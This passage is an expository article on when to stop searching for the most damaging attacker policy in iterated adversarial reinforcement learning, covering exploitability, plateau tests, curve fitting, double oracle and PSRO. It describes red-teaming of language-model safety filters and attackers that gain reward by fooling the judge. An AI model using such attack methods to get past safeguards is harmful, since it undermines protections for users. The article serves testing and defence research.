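# When to stop searching for the most-damaging policy in iterated adversarial reinforcement learning

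## What the search for a most-damaging policy involves

Adversarial reinforcement learning tests and hardens a learning system, the defender, by training a second system, the attacker, against it. The attacker learns by trial and error to do as much damage to the defender as it can. In the iterated form, the defender then trains against the attack that was found, a new attacker trains against the improved defender, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have run searches of this kind on board-game and poker programs, simulated robots and language models. Whoever ends a search is judging, openly or not, that it has already found the worst attack on the defender.

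### States, rewards and damage

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for problems in which earlier decisions affect later ones. An agent (the decision-maker) acts in an environment (everything else). At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent observes all or part of the state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for each observation. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game, and the return is the sum of its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return. One can calculate it if there are few states and the rules are known. Otherwise the agent has to learn from the episodes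 it plays.

For an attacker, reward means damage: goals scored, chips won, or the share of conversations in which a language model gives a forbidden answer. Write α for the attacker's policy, δ for the defender's, and

J(α, δ) = the expected damage per episode when α plays against δ.

Not every α counts. The threat model states what the attacker may see, change and spend, and so fixes a set Π of allowed policies. The most-damaging policy against δ is then

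α* = the α in Π that maximises J(α, δ).

It depends on the defender and on Π, so a search that changes either one has changed its target.

### Freezing the defender

Attacker and defender act in the same world, so the next state depends on both. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that state s turns into s′ when the attacker does a and the defender does b. A frozen defender, one whose parameters do not change while the attacker trains, picks b in state s with a fixed probability δ(b | s). One can therefore average its choice away:

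P_δ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b δ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The only action on the left-hand side is the attacker's. The defender is now part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Reinforcement learning has standard algorithms for such problems, and in simple cases they provably converge on the best policy. The attacker doesn't need to know δ; it only has to play against the defender and record what happens.

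Some defenders carry memory from one step to the next. This memory is also part of the state, so an attacker that cannot observe it faces a harder, partially observable problem.

The reduction fails if the defender learns at the same time. The probabilities δ(b | s) then change during training, and P_δ changes with them, so an action that did damage early may do none later. This is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, because the other agents have updated theirs. A rise in the training curve may therefore mean that the attacker improved or that the defender got worse, and a flat stretch may hide two changes that cancel out. The convergence proofs also no longer apply. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learners that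 ignore non-stationarity may fail to converge, although they sometimes do well enough in practice.

Training the attacker and defender in turn avoids most of this. In the inner loop, the developer freezes the defender and trains one attacker against it. In the outer loop, the developer trains the defender against that attacker, usually mixed with older attackers or normal opponents, before freezing the new defender and starting another inner loop. This produces a sequence of defenders and attackers, δ₁, α₁, δ₂, α₂ and so on. The developer must decide separately when to stop training the current attacker and when to stop adding rounds. Limited samples and computation constrain both decisions. Learning an optimal attacker requires more of each, which *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes as quite expensive, or unavailable, in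 some applications.

### Best response and exploitability

In game theory, a best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the attacker's best response to δ is also the most-damaging policy against δ, which is the target of the inner loop. In other games the two can differ. For example, the trading strategy that earns a rival the most money need not be the one that costs the defender the most.

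Damage alone does not show that a defender is badly made, since some games are hard on the defender however well it plays. Exploitability corrects for this. Let v* be the damage that the best possible defender would suffer from its own most-damaging attacker:

v* = min over δ′ of [ max over α of J(α, δ′) ]

exploitability of δ = [ max over α of J(α, δ) ] − v*

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A defender that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper, so its worst case is 1. A defender that picks among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, so v* is 0. The exploitability of always playing rock is therefore 1.

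For a pair of policies, the usual score averages the two sides' shortfalls. The game value v* then cancels, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, show, and what remains is

½ [ max over α′ of J(α′, δ) − min over δ′ of J(α, δ′) ].

Scoring a pair of policies therefore doesn't require solving the game, but it does require the two best responses. Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games such as heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which Timbers and colleagues put at around 10^160 decision points.

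They also point out that exploitability doesn't measure how hard the worst case is to find. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. The obscurity of a losing line may be some comfort to the defender's owner, but it is most of the difficulty in deciding when to stop searching.

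### A trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Suppose a training run ends with the attacker α̂. Whatever its quality, it is one member of Π, and the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value of any member:

J(α̂, δ) ≤ max over α in Π of J(α, δ)

The damage done by the trained attacker, J(α̂, δ), is a lower bound on the most damage any attacker could do. Running more evaluation games makes the estimate of J(α̂, δ) more precise but doesn't show how far it is below that maximum. An upper bound requires an argument that also covers attackers nobody has trained.

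*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) contains a partly accidental example of how loose the bound can be. A defender crosses a five-by-five grid towards a gold cell while avoiding a bomb, and loses a point for every step, up to a limit of 1,000 steps. The attacker can only misreport the defender's position, by at most one cell. One of the paper's defenders, designed to be cautious, keeps a list of the cells it might be in and chooses the action whose worst outcome over that list is least bad.

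Against attackers that could not see this list, the cautious defender had a mean return of −159 over 500 separately trained copies. Against attackers that could see it, the mean fell to −435. Strictly, these are two threat models, because seeing the list enlarges Π, and a larger Π can only raise the worst-case damage. But anyone who stopped at the first set of attackers would have badly overrated the defender.

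In the same experiment, the cautious defender averaged −687 with no attacker at all. Even with true reports of its position, it could not shorten its list enough to move with confidence, and about 70% of its episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. Every attacker could choose to report the true position, so a policy of doing nothing was in Π from the start, and on average it did more damage than either set of trained attackers. The trained attackers did less damage partly because they had trained against three other copies of the defender and did not transfer well to the 500, which they faced without further training. Still, the evaluation would have missed the greater damage if it had left out the trivial attacker.

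A lower bound can also be uninformative. In a pole-balancing task from the same work, attackers trained on the plain game reward never ended an episode during training against four of five cautious defenders, so they had no signal to learn from. Venkatesh and colleagues decline to count those runs as evidence of robustness. They are surely right, because such attackers test a defender very little.

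### An attacker with two routes

The true worst case in the grid world is unknown, so an example where it is known is useful, even if the example is invented.

Suppose the attacker has four actions at each step, and the defender is frozen. One opening action quickly leads to 0.3 damage, whatever the attacker does next. Another is the first in a specific sequence of eight actions that does 1.0 damage if completed. Everything else does 0 damage, including a mistake partway through the sequence. Anyone who knows these rules can see that the most-damaging policy follows the eight-action sequence, with an expected damage of 1.0.

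The attacker cannot read the rules. If it starts by acting at random, it completes the short route in one episode out of four and the long route in one out of 4^8 = 65,536. The short route contributes 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 to the average damage of random play, and the long route contributes about 0.000015, some five thousand times less. An algorithm that reinforces whatever has produced damage so far will have plenty of evidence for the short route before it has any for the long one, and the attacker cannot tell from a score of 0.3 that 1.0 is possible.

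### Three claims about a finished search

The statement that an attack search "has converged" can carry any of three claims, which differ a great deal in strength:

- **The plateau claim:** this run has stopped improving.
- **The worst-case claim:** no allowed attacker does more damage to this defender. In symbols, J(α, δ) ≤ J(α̂, δ) for every α in Π.
- **The tolerance claim:** the outer loop has left no attack above a stated tolerance ε. In symbols, J(α, δ_K) ≤ ε for every α in Π, where δ_K is the final defender.

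An attacker that has settled on the short route scores 0.3 in every episode. Its curve is flat, so the plateau claim is true, but the worst-case claim is wrong by 0.7. In the next round of the outer loop, the defender trains until the short route yields nothing. A new attacker then starts from random play, finds no damage in several thousand episodes and keeps scoring 0. If the developer has set ε at 0.1 and stops here, the tolerance claim is false, because the long route still does 1.0 damage. The defender never encountered that route in training, so it didn't learn to block it.

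Anyone can check the plateau claim by looking at a graph of one attacker's progress. Such a graph cannot establish the worst-case or tolerance claims, because they cover every policy in Π and nearly all of those policies are untried. These two claims also differ from each other. A proof that no attacker can do more than 1.0 damage to this defender would establish the worst-case claim for the long route but refute the tolerance claim. A proof that damage can never exceed 0.1 would establish the tolerance claim without identifying the most damaging policy. The worst-case claim also goes out of date quickly, because it concerns one δ, which the next round of defender training replaces.

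### The simulated humanoids

In *Adversarial Policies*, an early and much-cited demonstration of learned attackers, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that controlled two-legged robots in a physics simulator. Other researchers had already trained these defenders by self-play (against old versions of their opponents) for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the defenders and trained each attacker for 20 million steps, with a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

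In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The learned attacker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the same attacker in 99% of games, so the attack worked through what the runner observed. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, adds that such attackers do not look like challenging opponents to people, which would make the worst case hard to find by hand. The approach later worked in Go, where *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a 99.9% win rate against the program KataGo playing without search.

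Gleave and colleagues chose the figure of 20 million training steps by inspection, after seeing diminishing returns from further training. In the sumo game, the resulting attackers were plainly not the worst case. An attacker that falls over in this game loses at once, so the learned policy knelt in the centre of the ring instead. One defender fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the kneeling attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other defenders. In the same set of results, ordinary opponents from the existing pool beat those two defenders more often.

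They then ran one iteration of the outer loop, retraining the runner against its attacker. The attacker's win rate dropped to around 10%. But a new attacker, trained by the same method against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the original had before the retraining, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. A developer who had tested the runner only against the old attacker would have concluded that the defence had worked.

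Gleave and colleagues describe the attack as a lower bound on exploitability, by which they mean performance against the worst-case opponent, without subtracting v*. Gleave recommends the same kind of test for any safety-critical policy. The retrained runner seemed meaningfully more robust, since the new attacker had to make physical contact, though it might have other failures that nobody had found.

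## When to stop training a single attacker

An attacker can keep training against a frozen defender for as long as compute is available. Gleave and colleagues judged by eye when to stop training theirs. Other developers stop when the attacker wins often enough, when its score stops rising, or when a fixed budget runs out. Some fit a curve to the scores so far to estimate how much improvement is left. All these rules depend on the damage score being accurate, so a faulty score can undermine all of them.

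### A success threshold

Under a threshold rule, the developer regularly measures the attacker's win rate or attack success rate (the share of attempts in which it achieves its goal) and stops training once the rate passes a preset level. If the attacker's true win rate is 70%, the worst-case win rate is at least 70%. That is often enough, for instance when the developer wants to show that the defender has a serious weakness or needs an opponent for the next round of defender training.

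The rule shows that an attack is good enough, but not that it is the most damaging one. It stops an attacker that would never get beyond 70% at the same point as one on its way to 95%. In the invented example with two routes, a threshold of 0.25 ends the run on the short route, which does 0.3 damage, although the long route does 1.0. Raising the threshold to 0.5 doesn't help an attacker that is stuck on the short route, because it never reaches 0.5 and some other rule has to end the run.

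Repeated checking also makes an attacker more likely to pass a threshold by luck. Suppose an attacker's true win rate is 65%, the threshold is 70%, and each check uses 200 games. The attacker has about a 6% chance of passing a single check, but about a 71% chance of passing at least one of twenty independent checks. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they stay valid however often one checks.

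### The AlphaStar exploiters

DeepMind combined a threshold with a time limit in AlphaStar, the program that reached the top human league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a "league" of almost 900 players, most of them saved copies from different points in training. DeepMind wanted to make three main agents strong, one for each of the game's races. The other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses.

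| Agent | Win rate that ends the run | Timeout | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main exploiter | Over 70% against all three main agents | 4 × 10⁹ steps | Always restarts from the policy learned from human games |
| League exploiter | Over 70% against every player in the league | 2 × 10⁹ steps | Restarts from that policy with 25% probability |

At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, the timeouts are roughly 22 and 11 hours. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league whichever condition ends the run. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games also trains against earlier versions of the main agents, which gives it more wins to learn from.

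This is a sensible way to produce varied opponents, and DeepMind used it for that, but it is not a search for the worst case. An exploiter that timed out with few wins was added to the league just like one that had passed 70%. The defender was also not frozen, since the main agents kept learning while the exploiters trained. Researchers hardening Go programs have used win-rate thresholds too.

The main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this, together with the main agents' better results against held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies, as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. They probably had, but with a fixed timeout, the exploiters would also do worse if the remaining weaknesses took more than four billion steps to find. The games against human players don't rule this out because, as the same paper notes, they do not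 directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

### A plateau test

In a plateau test, the developer saves copies of the attacker (checkpoints) during training and scores each one. The developer stops the run when a set number of checkpoints in a row fail to beat the best score so far, or when the trend over recent checkpoints is too small to distinguish from zero. Meeting either condition shows only that any improvement is too slow for the test to detect. The slowest improvement it can detect depends on the number of evaluation games.

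Suppose each checkpoint plays 200 games, and the attacker wins about half of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A comparison of two checkpoints contains both their errors, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 5 points. By the usual 95% standard, the later checkpoint has to score about 10 points higher before the gain counts as real.

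If the attacker improves steadily by half a point per checkpoint, then after ten more checkpoints it is 5 points better, which is only one standard error. Comparing the first and last checkpoints will miss the improvement about five times in six, and fitting a straight line to all eleven scores will still miss it about two times in three. But at the same rate, another sixty checkpoints would take the attacker from 55% to 85%.

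The "no new best" version is also weak because one lucky score can set a record that is hard for later checkpoints to beat. Suppose a checkpoint with a true win rate of 50% happens to score 57%, and the attacker's true win rate then rises by half a percentage point at each checkpoint. There is about a 27% chance that none of the next ten checkpoints beats the record, in which case a developer who stops after ten failures would end the run while the attacker was still improving.

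Playing more games at each checkpoint makes the measurements more precise, but it takes 2,500 games per checkpoint to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. However many games are played, a flat curve doesn't show whether the attacker would improve with further training, because some real plateaus are temporary.

### Picking the best checkpoint

At the end of a run, developers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest score. On average, that score overestimates the checkpoint's true win rate, because the developer has selected partly for luck. If twenty checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 200 games, the best of them will score 56.6% on average. With a hundred checkpoints, the expected best score is about 59%. The bias is smaller, but still present, when the checkpoints differ in true strength.

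The developer can correct the bias by playing new games with the chosen checkpoint and reporting only the score from those games. Luck in the old games doesn't affect the new ones, so the new score is unbiased. With 1,000 new games and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the developer dislikes the result and tries the runner-up instead, the bias comes back.

This matters more here than in ordinary model selection. A trained attacker's actual damage is a lower bound on the worst case, but an inflated estimate of that damage may exceed the worst case. Fresh games correct the chosen checkpoint's score but don't show that it was the strongest of the twenty.

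Tests of language models often also take the maximum over repeated attempts at the same request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the second generated one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% for p = 0.01 and K = 392. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also reached 83% without any attack method by sending each harmful request, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a setting that makes its answers more random.

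Fresh evaluation doesn't remove this effect, because success within 50 attempts is a different quantity from success at the first attempt. In a related experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues chose the response with one scoring model and judged its success with another, and the success rate fell only modestly. Both quantities are legitimate, but a threshold such as "stop at 80%" means little unless the threat model specifies how many attempts the attacker gets.

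### A fixed budget, alone or combined

Under a budget rule, the developer stops training after a preset number of steps, rounds or hours of computation, and doesn't need a score to decide when to stop. For example, in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against the safety filters of a financial-services language model for 50 rounds of 48 attacks each.

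If training stops at a fixed compute budget, the result shows how damaging an attack the method found with that much computation. Using the same budget also lets a developer compare two defenders. But an attacker may still be improving when the budget runs out, and the comparison can make a defender look stronger than it is if its weaknesses just take longer to find. A budget that was ample in the first round of the outer loop may be much too small by the fifth.

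In practice the rules work better together, though no combination can establish the worst-case claim. AlphaStar's exploiters stopped at a threshold or a timeout, whichever came first, which saves computation. A developer who cares more about strong attacks can require both a minimum number of steps and a plateau, with a maximum budget as a backstop. Recording which condition ended each run is useful because passing a threshold shows that a strong attack exists, while reaching a timeout shows only that this run didn't find one in time.

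### Extrapolating the curve

Curve extrapolation tries to do better by predicting scores that the attacker hasn't reached yet. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed the best-known version for language models learning mathematics. It applies to any score with an upper limit, including an attack success rate. They fit an S-shaped curve:

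R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the score after computation C, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They usually dropped the scores from about the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), which are often erratic, and then fitted A, B and C_mid to the remaining scores.

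For one version of their standard training method, the fit gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With these values, the formula gives about 90% of the total gain at 8,000 GPU-hours and about 97% at 16,000. A developer could reasonably decide that the extra 7 percentage points aren't worth doubling the compute.

In a test of the method on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores levelled off near 0.65. Khatri and colleagues estimated an error margin of 0.02 on the ceiling from three repeated runs at a smaller scale. But the prediction depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, the form usually fitted to earlier stages of language-model training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same half of the run, and 0.74 when the fit left out more of the early scores.

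Even an accurate ceiling applies only to the training method used. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so 0.52 was not the most this model could learn. In other experiments, longer answers and larger batches each raised it from 0.61 to 0.645. For an attacker, A estimates where the current training method will level off, and the most damaging policy in Π may be far above that level.

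Later work also shows that the ceiling is hard to estimate early. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of training. One was the S-curve, and the other was a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued to step 350, at nearly twice the computation, a model trained on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, whereas a model trained on mathematics and programming bent towards a plateau. The researchers could not tell from the first 200 steps which to expect. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes more generally that one cannot reliably identify the ceiling without training long enough to reach saturation. This makes the method much less useful as a stopping rule, because by then the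 developer can see the plateau anyway.

A stable fit does not guarantee that the fitted ceiling is accurate either. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), randomly discarding half of the data moved the fitted ceiling by only 1.1%. The paper still treats the ceiling as an additional measure rather than a substitute for long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

Single runs are harder to predict than averages. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports excellent S-curve fits to the average of 134 tasks, but describes the path of any one task as noisy and idiosyncratic. An attacker training against one defender looks much more like a single task than like the average. Some runs don't follow an S-curve, and for these *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) takes the highest observed score as the ceiling. Using that ceiling in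 a stopping rule is circular, because the highest observed score depends on when training stops. It also brings back the bias of picking the best checkpoint.

The broadest test so far is less encouraging than the 100,000-hour run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and asked forecasters to predict each one from its first 20%. On reinforcement-learning rewards, the best curve-fitting method in their main comparison reduced the error by only about 13% relative to assuming the score would stay at its last value. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, reduced it by 43%, and about a third of its lead came from descriptions of the experiment and its code. No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail. Forecasters will have less to work with for most attackers than Khatri and colleagues had, with their stable training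 method, clean held-out scores and half of each run.

### Why a fitted ceiling cannot foresee a jump

Some learning curves stay flat for a long time and then shoot up. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write programs for a puzzle game in a notation they had invented. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first gave partial credit for every test case a program passed, then rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Then the model found the key strategy, and its success rate climbed to nearly 100%.

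A plateau test with any ordinary patience would have ended this run at close to zero. Extrapolation would have done no better, and the formula shows why. While C is far below C_mid, the S-curve is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · (C / C_mid)^B.

A and C_mid now appear only in the combination (A − R₀) / C_mid^B. A low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached much later can therefore produce the same early scores, and fitting a curve to those scores can't distinguish them. If the scores are flat apart from noise, a ceiling at the current level fits as well as any other.

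The attacker on the short route poses a related problem. Its scores rise and level off at 0.3, so an S-curve fits them well and gives a ceiling of 0.3. An S-curve has only one rise, so it can't represent a second rise to 1.0 when the attacker discovers the long route. The earlier scores would be the same whether or not that route existed.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such jumps can occur in a mathematical model of training on tasks of mixed length. In this model, the reward on each longer task can stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. During the flat stretch, practice on shorter tasks keeps improving the trained model's internal features, even after the rewards for those tasks have levelled off. Plateau tests and fitted ceilings can't detect this improvement because they use only the reward curve.

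Not every plateau is worth waiting out. When Sun and colleagues trained the same model on the all-or-nothing reward from the start, without the partial-credit stage, it made no progress because it never produced a success to learn from. Early in training, the failed run and the run that later succeeded had nearly the same curve.

### When the damage score is wrong

So far the score has at least measured real damage. In chess or StarCraft the rules decide who won, but an attack on a language model usually needs a judge, often another language model, to decide whether the response was harmful. If the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly credits a share FPR of failures, an attacker whose true success rate is α will on average score

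TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured attack success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Training can greatly amplify the judge's errors because it changes which attacks the judge sees. Suppose an attacker never really succeeds, but 5% of its attempts use a phrasing that leads the judge to count a harmless response as a success. Training reinforces that phrasing as it would a real attack, so the attacker uses it more often, and the measured success rate climbs from 5% towards 100% while the real rate stays at 0. The measured rate passes any threshold and then levels off, and a fitted curve would put its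 ceiling close to 100%. The developer would mistake a flaw in the judge for a devastating attack.

The attacker may also be unable to leave this state. Liu and colleagues' training method compares the 12 attacks written for the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 12 get the maximum score, none is above average, and the trainer skips the group as uninformative. The false success would then stop the attacker from learning anything more from that goal.

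Liu and colleagues identify two ways an attack can win without doing the intended damage. In one task, the attacker must include a given piece of personal information in a text without a detector noticing it. The detector also finds nothing if the attacker leaves the information out or changes one digit of a phone number, so the reward has to check that the information is there. Their training system already does this by direct matching, but a strict match also rejects genuine disguises, such as a name written in unusual Unicode letters. In a test on 800 attacker-written cases, the best checking method wrongly accepted 2.5% of the cases without the information and wrongly rejected 3% of those with it.

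The other kind of false win occurs when the judge credits an attack for something other than its goal. In an invented example from the paper, the attacker's goal is to get a recipe for chocolate cake, but the model gives away somebody's email address and phone number instead, and the judge records a success. The leak is harmful, but it isn't what the attack was meant to achieve. To find real cases, the researchers selected 274 recorded successes in which the written explanation from the judge, the language model Opus 4.8, suggested a mismatch. One researcher reviewed all 274 by hand and found that every attack had missed its goal. Because they selected only suspicious cases, this doesn't show how common such errors are.

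A second judge, a commercial model called Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false wins. But it also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited in a larger set of recorded attacks, so some of its apparent skill may just be strictness. Training a judge to imitate Opus doesn't solve the problem, because the new judge can reproduce Opus's mistakes. A small model trained on Opus's verdicts came to agree with them 92% of the time.

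Liu and colleagues note that a judge's error doesn't prove the attacker learned to exploit it, and they did not test how better judging would change training. The runaway case above could therefore happen in their system, but they did not observe it. Guarding against it takes fairly little work: before accepting that a run is over, people can check a sample of its recorded successes by hand. The sample should come from the final attacker, because a judge that was reliable on the attacks at the start of training may be wrong about nearly all of those at the end.

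## When to stop alternating between attacker and defender

After an attacker has finished training, the developer must decide whether to retrain the defender and begin another round. For games in which one can compute exact best responses for both sides, an algorithm from 2003 has a stopping rule backed by a proof. Later methods apply this rule to much larger games, where the proof no longer holds.

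### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), call their method the double oracle algorithm. An oracle here is any procedure that returns an exact best response to a fixed opponent, and the algorithm needs one for each side. It keeps a list of attackers and a list of defenders, each starting with a single arbitrary policy, and repeats four steps:

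1. Fill in a table of the damage J(α, δ) for every listed attacker against every listed defender, and solve this restricted game, for example by linear programming. The solution is a mixture p of the listed attackers and a mixture q of the listed defenders, such that neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities.
2. Compute the attacker's best response to q, searching all of Π and not just the list. Call its damage u.
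3. Compute the defender's best response to p, searching every possible defender. Call the damage it suffers l.
4. Stop if neither response improves on the restricted solution. Otherwise add both responses to the lists and go back to step 1.

A mixture is itself a policy. A player using one draws a policy from the list at the start of each episode, with the given probabilities, and plays it until the episode ends.

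Even before the algorithm stops, the defender can hold every attacker to at most u damage by playing q, and the attacker can do at least l damage to every defender by playing p. The game value v*, which is the damage when both sides play perfectly, must therefore be between l and u. McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping as soon as the gap u − l is below a chosen tolerance ε. The worst-case damage under q is then less than ε above the best that any defender could achieve.

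### Why the stop is a proof

Let w be the damage when p plays q. If neither side's best response improves on the restricted solution, then u and l both equal w, which means that

J(α, q) ≤ w for every attacker α in Π, and

J(p, δ) ≥ w for every defender δ.

The first line shows that q never suffers more than w. The second shows that every other defender suffers at least w from p, so no defender has a better worst case than q. Likewise, with the sides exchanged, no attacker can guarantee more damage than p. The two mixtures are therefore an equilibrium of the whole game, even if the lists contain only a tiny fraction of its policies.

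The algorithm is also certain to reach such a stop if each side has finitely many deterministic policies, because every round that doesn't end the search adds at least one new policy. If the lists come to include every deterministic policy, the restricted game is the whole game.

This establishes the worst-case claim for q, and also the tolerance claim if w is within the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't extend to the individual policies in the mixture. For example, the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors mixes three policies, each of which loses every round to some opponent.

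McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that has to cross a mapped room while an opponent hides sensors in it. The robot is the defender, and damage is the length of its path plus a penalty for passing through a sensor's view. A standard shortest-path method finds the robot's exact best response, and trying every sensor position finds the opponent's. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the algorithm took 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds. Solving the whole game at once took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. Although each side's list had about thirty policies at the end, the result covers every path through the grid.

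### Replacing the exact best response with learning

Nobody can compute exact best responses in StarCraft or in a conversation with a language model. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) replaces them with policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, in a method called Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). Each side's list of policies starts with one that acts at random. In each round, each side trains a new neural network against frozen opponents, drawn anew every episode from the other side's current mixture. The trained network joins its side's list, and simulated games fill in the missing entries of the damage table.

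The mixture doesn't have to be an equilibrium of the restricted game. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives plain alternation. Equal weights give fictitious play, an older method in which each side responds to the average of everything its opponent has played. With equilibrium weights, PSRO is the double oracle algorithm with learned responses.

That exception removes the proof. Suppose the trained attacker does damage û against q, and that it falls short of the exact best response by at most η. Then all one knows is that

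u ≤ û + η.

The defender also has a shortfall, so the true gap may exceed the measured gap by the sum of the two shortfalls. A measured gap of 0 therefore guarantees an equilibrium only if both shortfalls are 0. A bound on η would already limit how far the trained attacker can be from the worst case, but researchers have measured η only in cases where they could also compute the exact answer and so needed PSRO least.

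An exact best response does at least as well as the mixture it replaces, because it could copy the best policy in that mixture. So if a newly trained attacker does less damage to q than p does, its training fell short and η is not 0. An attacker that does only as much damage as p may also be far from the best.

The outer loop's stopping point also depends on the rule used to stop the inner loop. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained each response for 100,000 episodes in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, and for 1.5 million time steps in the card game Goofspiel. In Leduc poker, "neither side gains" therefore means that neither side gained within 100,000 episodes. They also estimated each entry of the damage table from 3,000 games. If the winner of each game gained one point and the loser lost one, the standard error of an entry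 could be as large as 0.018, so a gain of 0.01 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

Lanctot and colleagues found the rounds slow, partly because each new network had to learn basic play from scratch. Their faster version trains the networks for all rounds in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the networks from earlier rounds. The developer has to fix the number of rounds in advance, which is a budget rule for the outer loop.

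### A learner that never finds scissors

The stopping rule can either succeed or fail in rock-paper-scissors. As before, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and both lists start with rock.

With exact best responses, each side answers rock with paper and gains 1, so paper joins both lists. In the restricted game of rock and paper, both sides should always play paper, because it beats rock and draws with itself. The best response to paper is scissors, which again gains 1. Once scissors joins the lists, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Neither side can then gain by deviating, so the algorithm stops correctly. As Lanctot and colleagues point out, the algorithm had to list every policy in the game, because the only equilibrium uses all three.

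Now suppose that the learner never discovers scissors. The first round goes as before. In the second, each side trains against paper and finds no better reply than paper, which gains nothing. The measured gap is 0, so the rule ends the alternation. Both sides end up always playing paper, although either could gain 1 by switching to scissors. The shortfall η is 1, equal to the defender's entire worst-case loss.

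No real learner would miss one move out of three, but in a long game the equivalent of scissors may be a precise sequence of actions, like the eight-action route in the earlier example. More rounds wouldn't help if they all used the same learner and budget, because the learner would train against paper each time and again find only paper.

Pooling the policies from several runs is a somewhat better test, since another run may have found what this one missed. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) checked this practice in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, using poker games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Mixtures that were highly exploitable in the true game could look almost unexploitable against the pooled policies. The error also differed between methods, so mixtures from fictitious play looked less exploitable than those from a competing method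 when they were actually more exploitable.

### Why another round can make the defender worse

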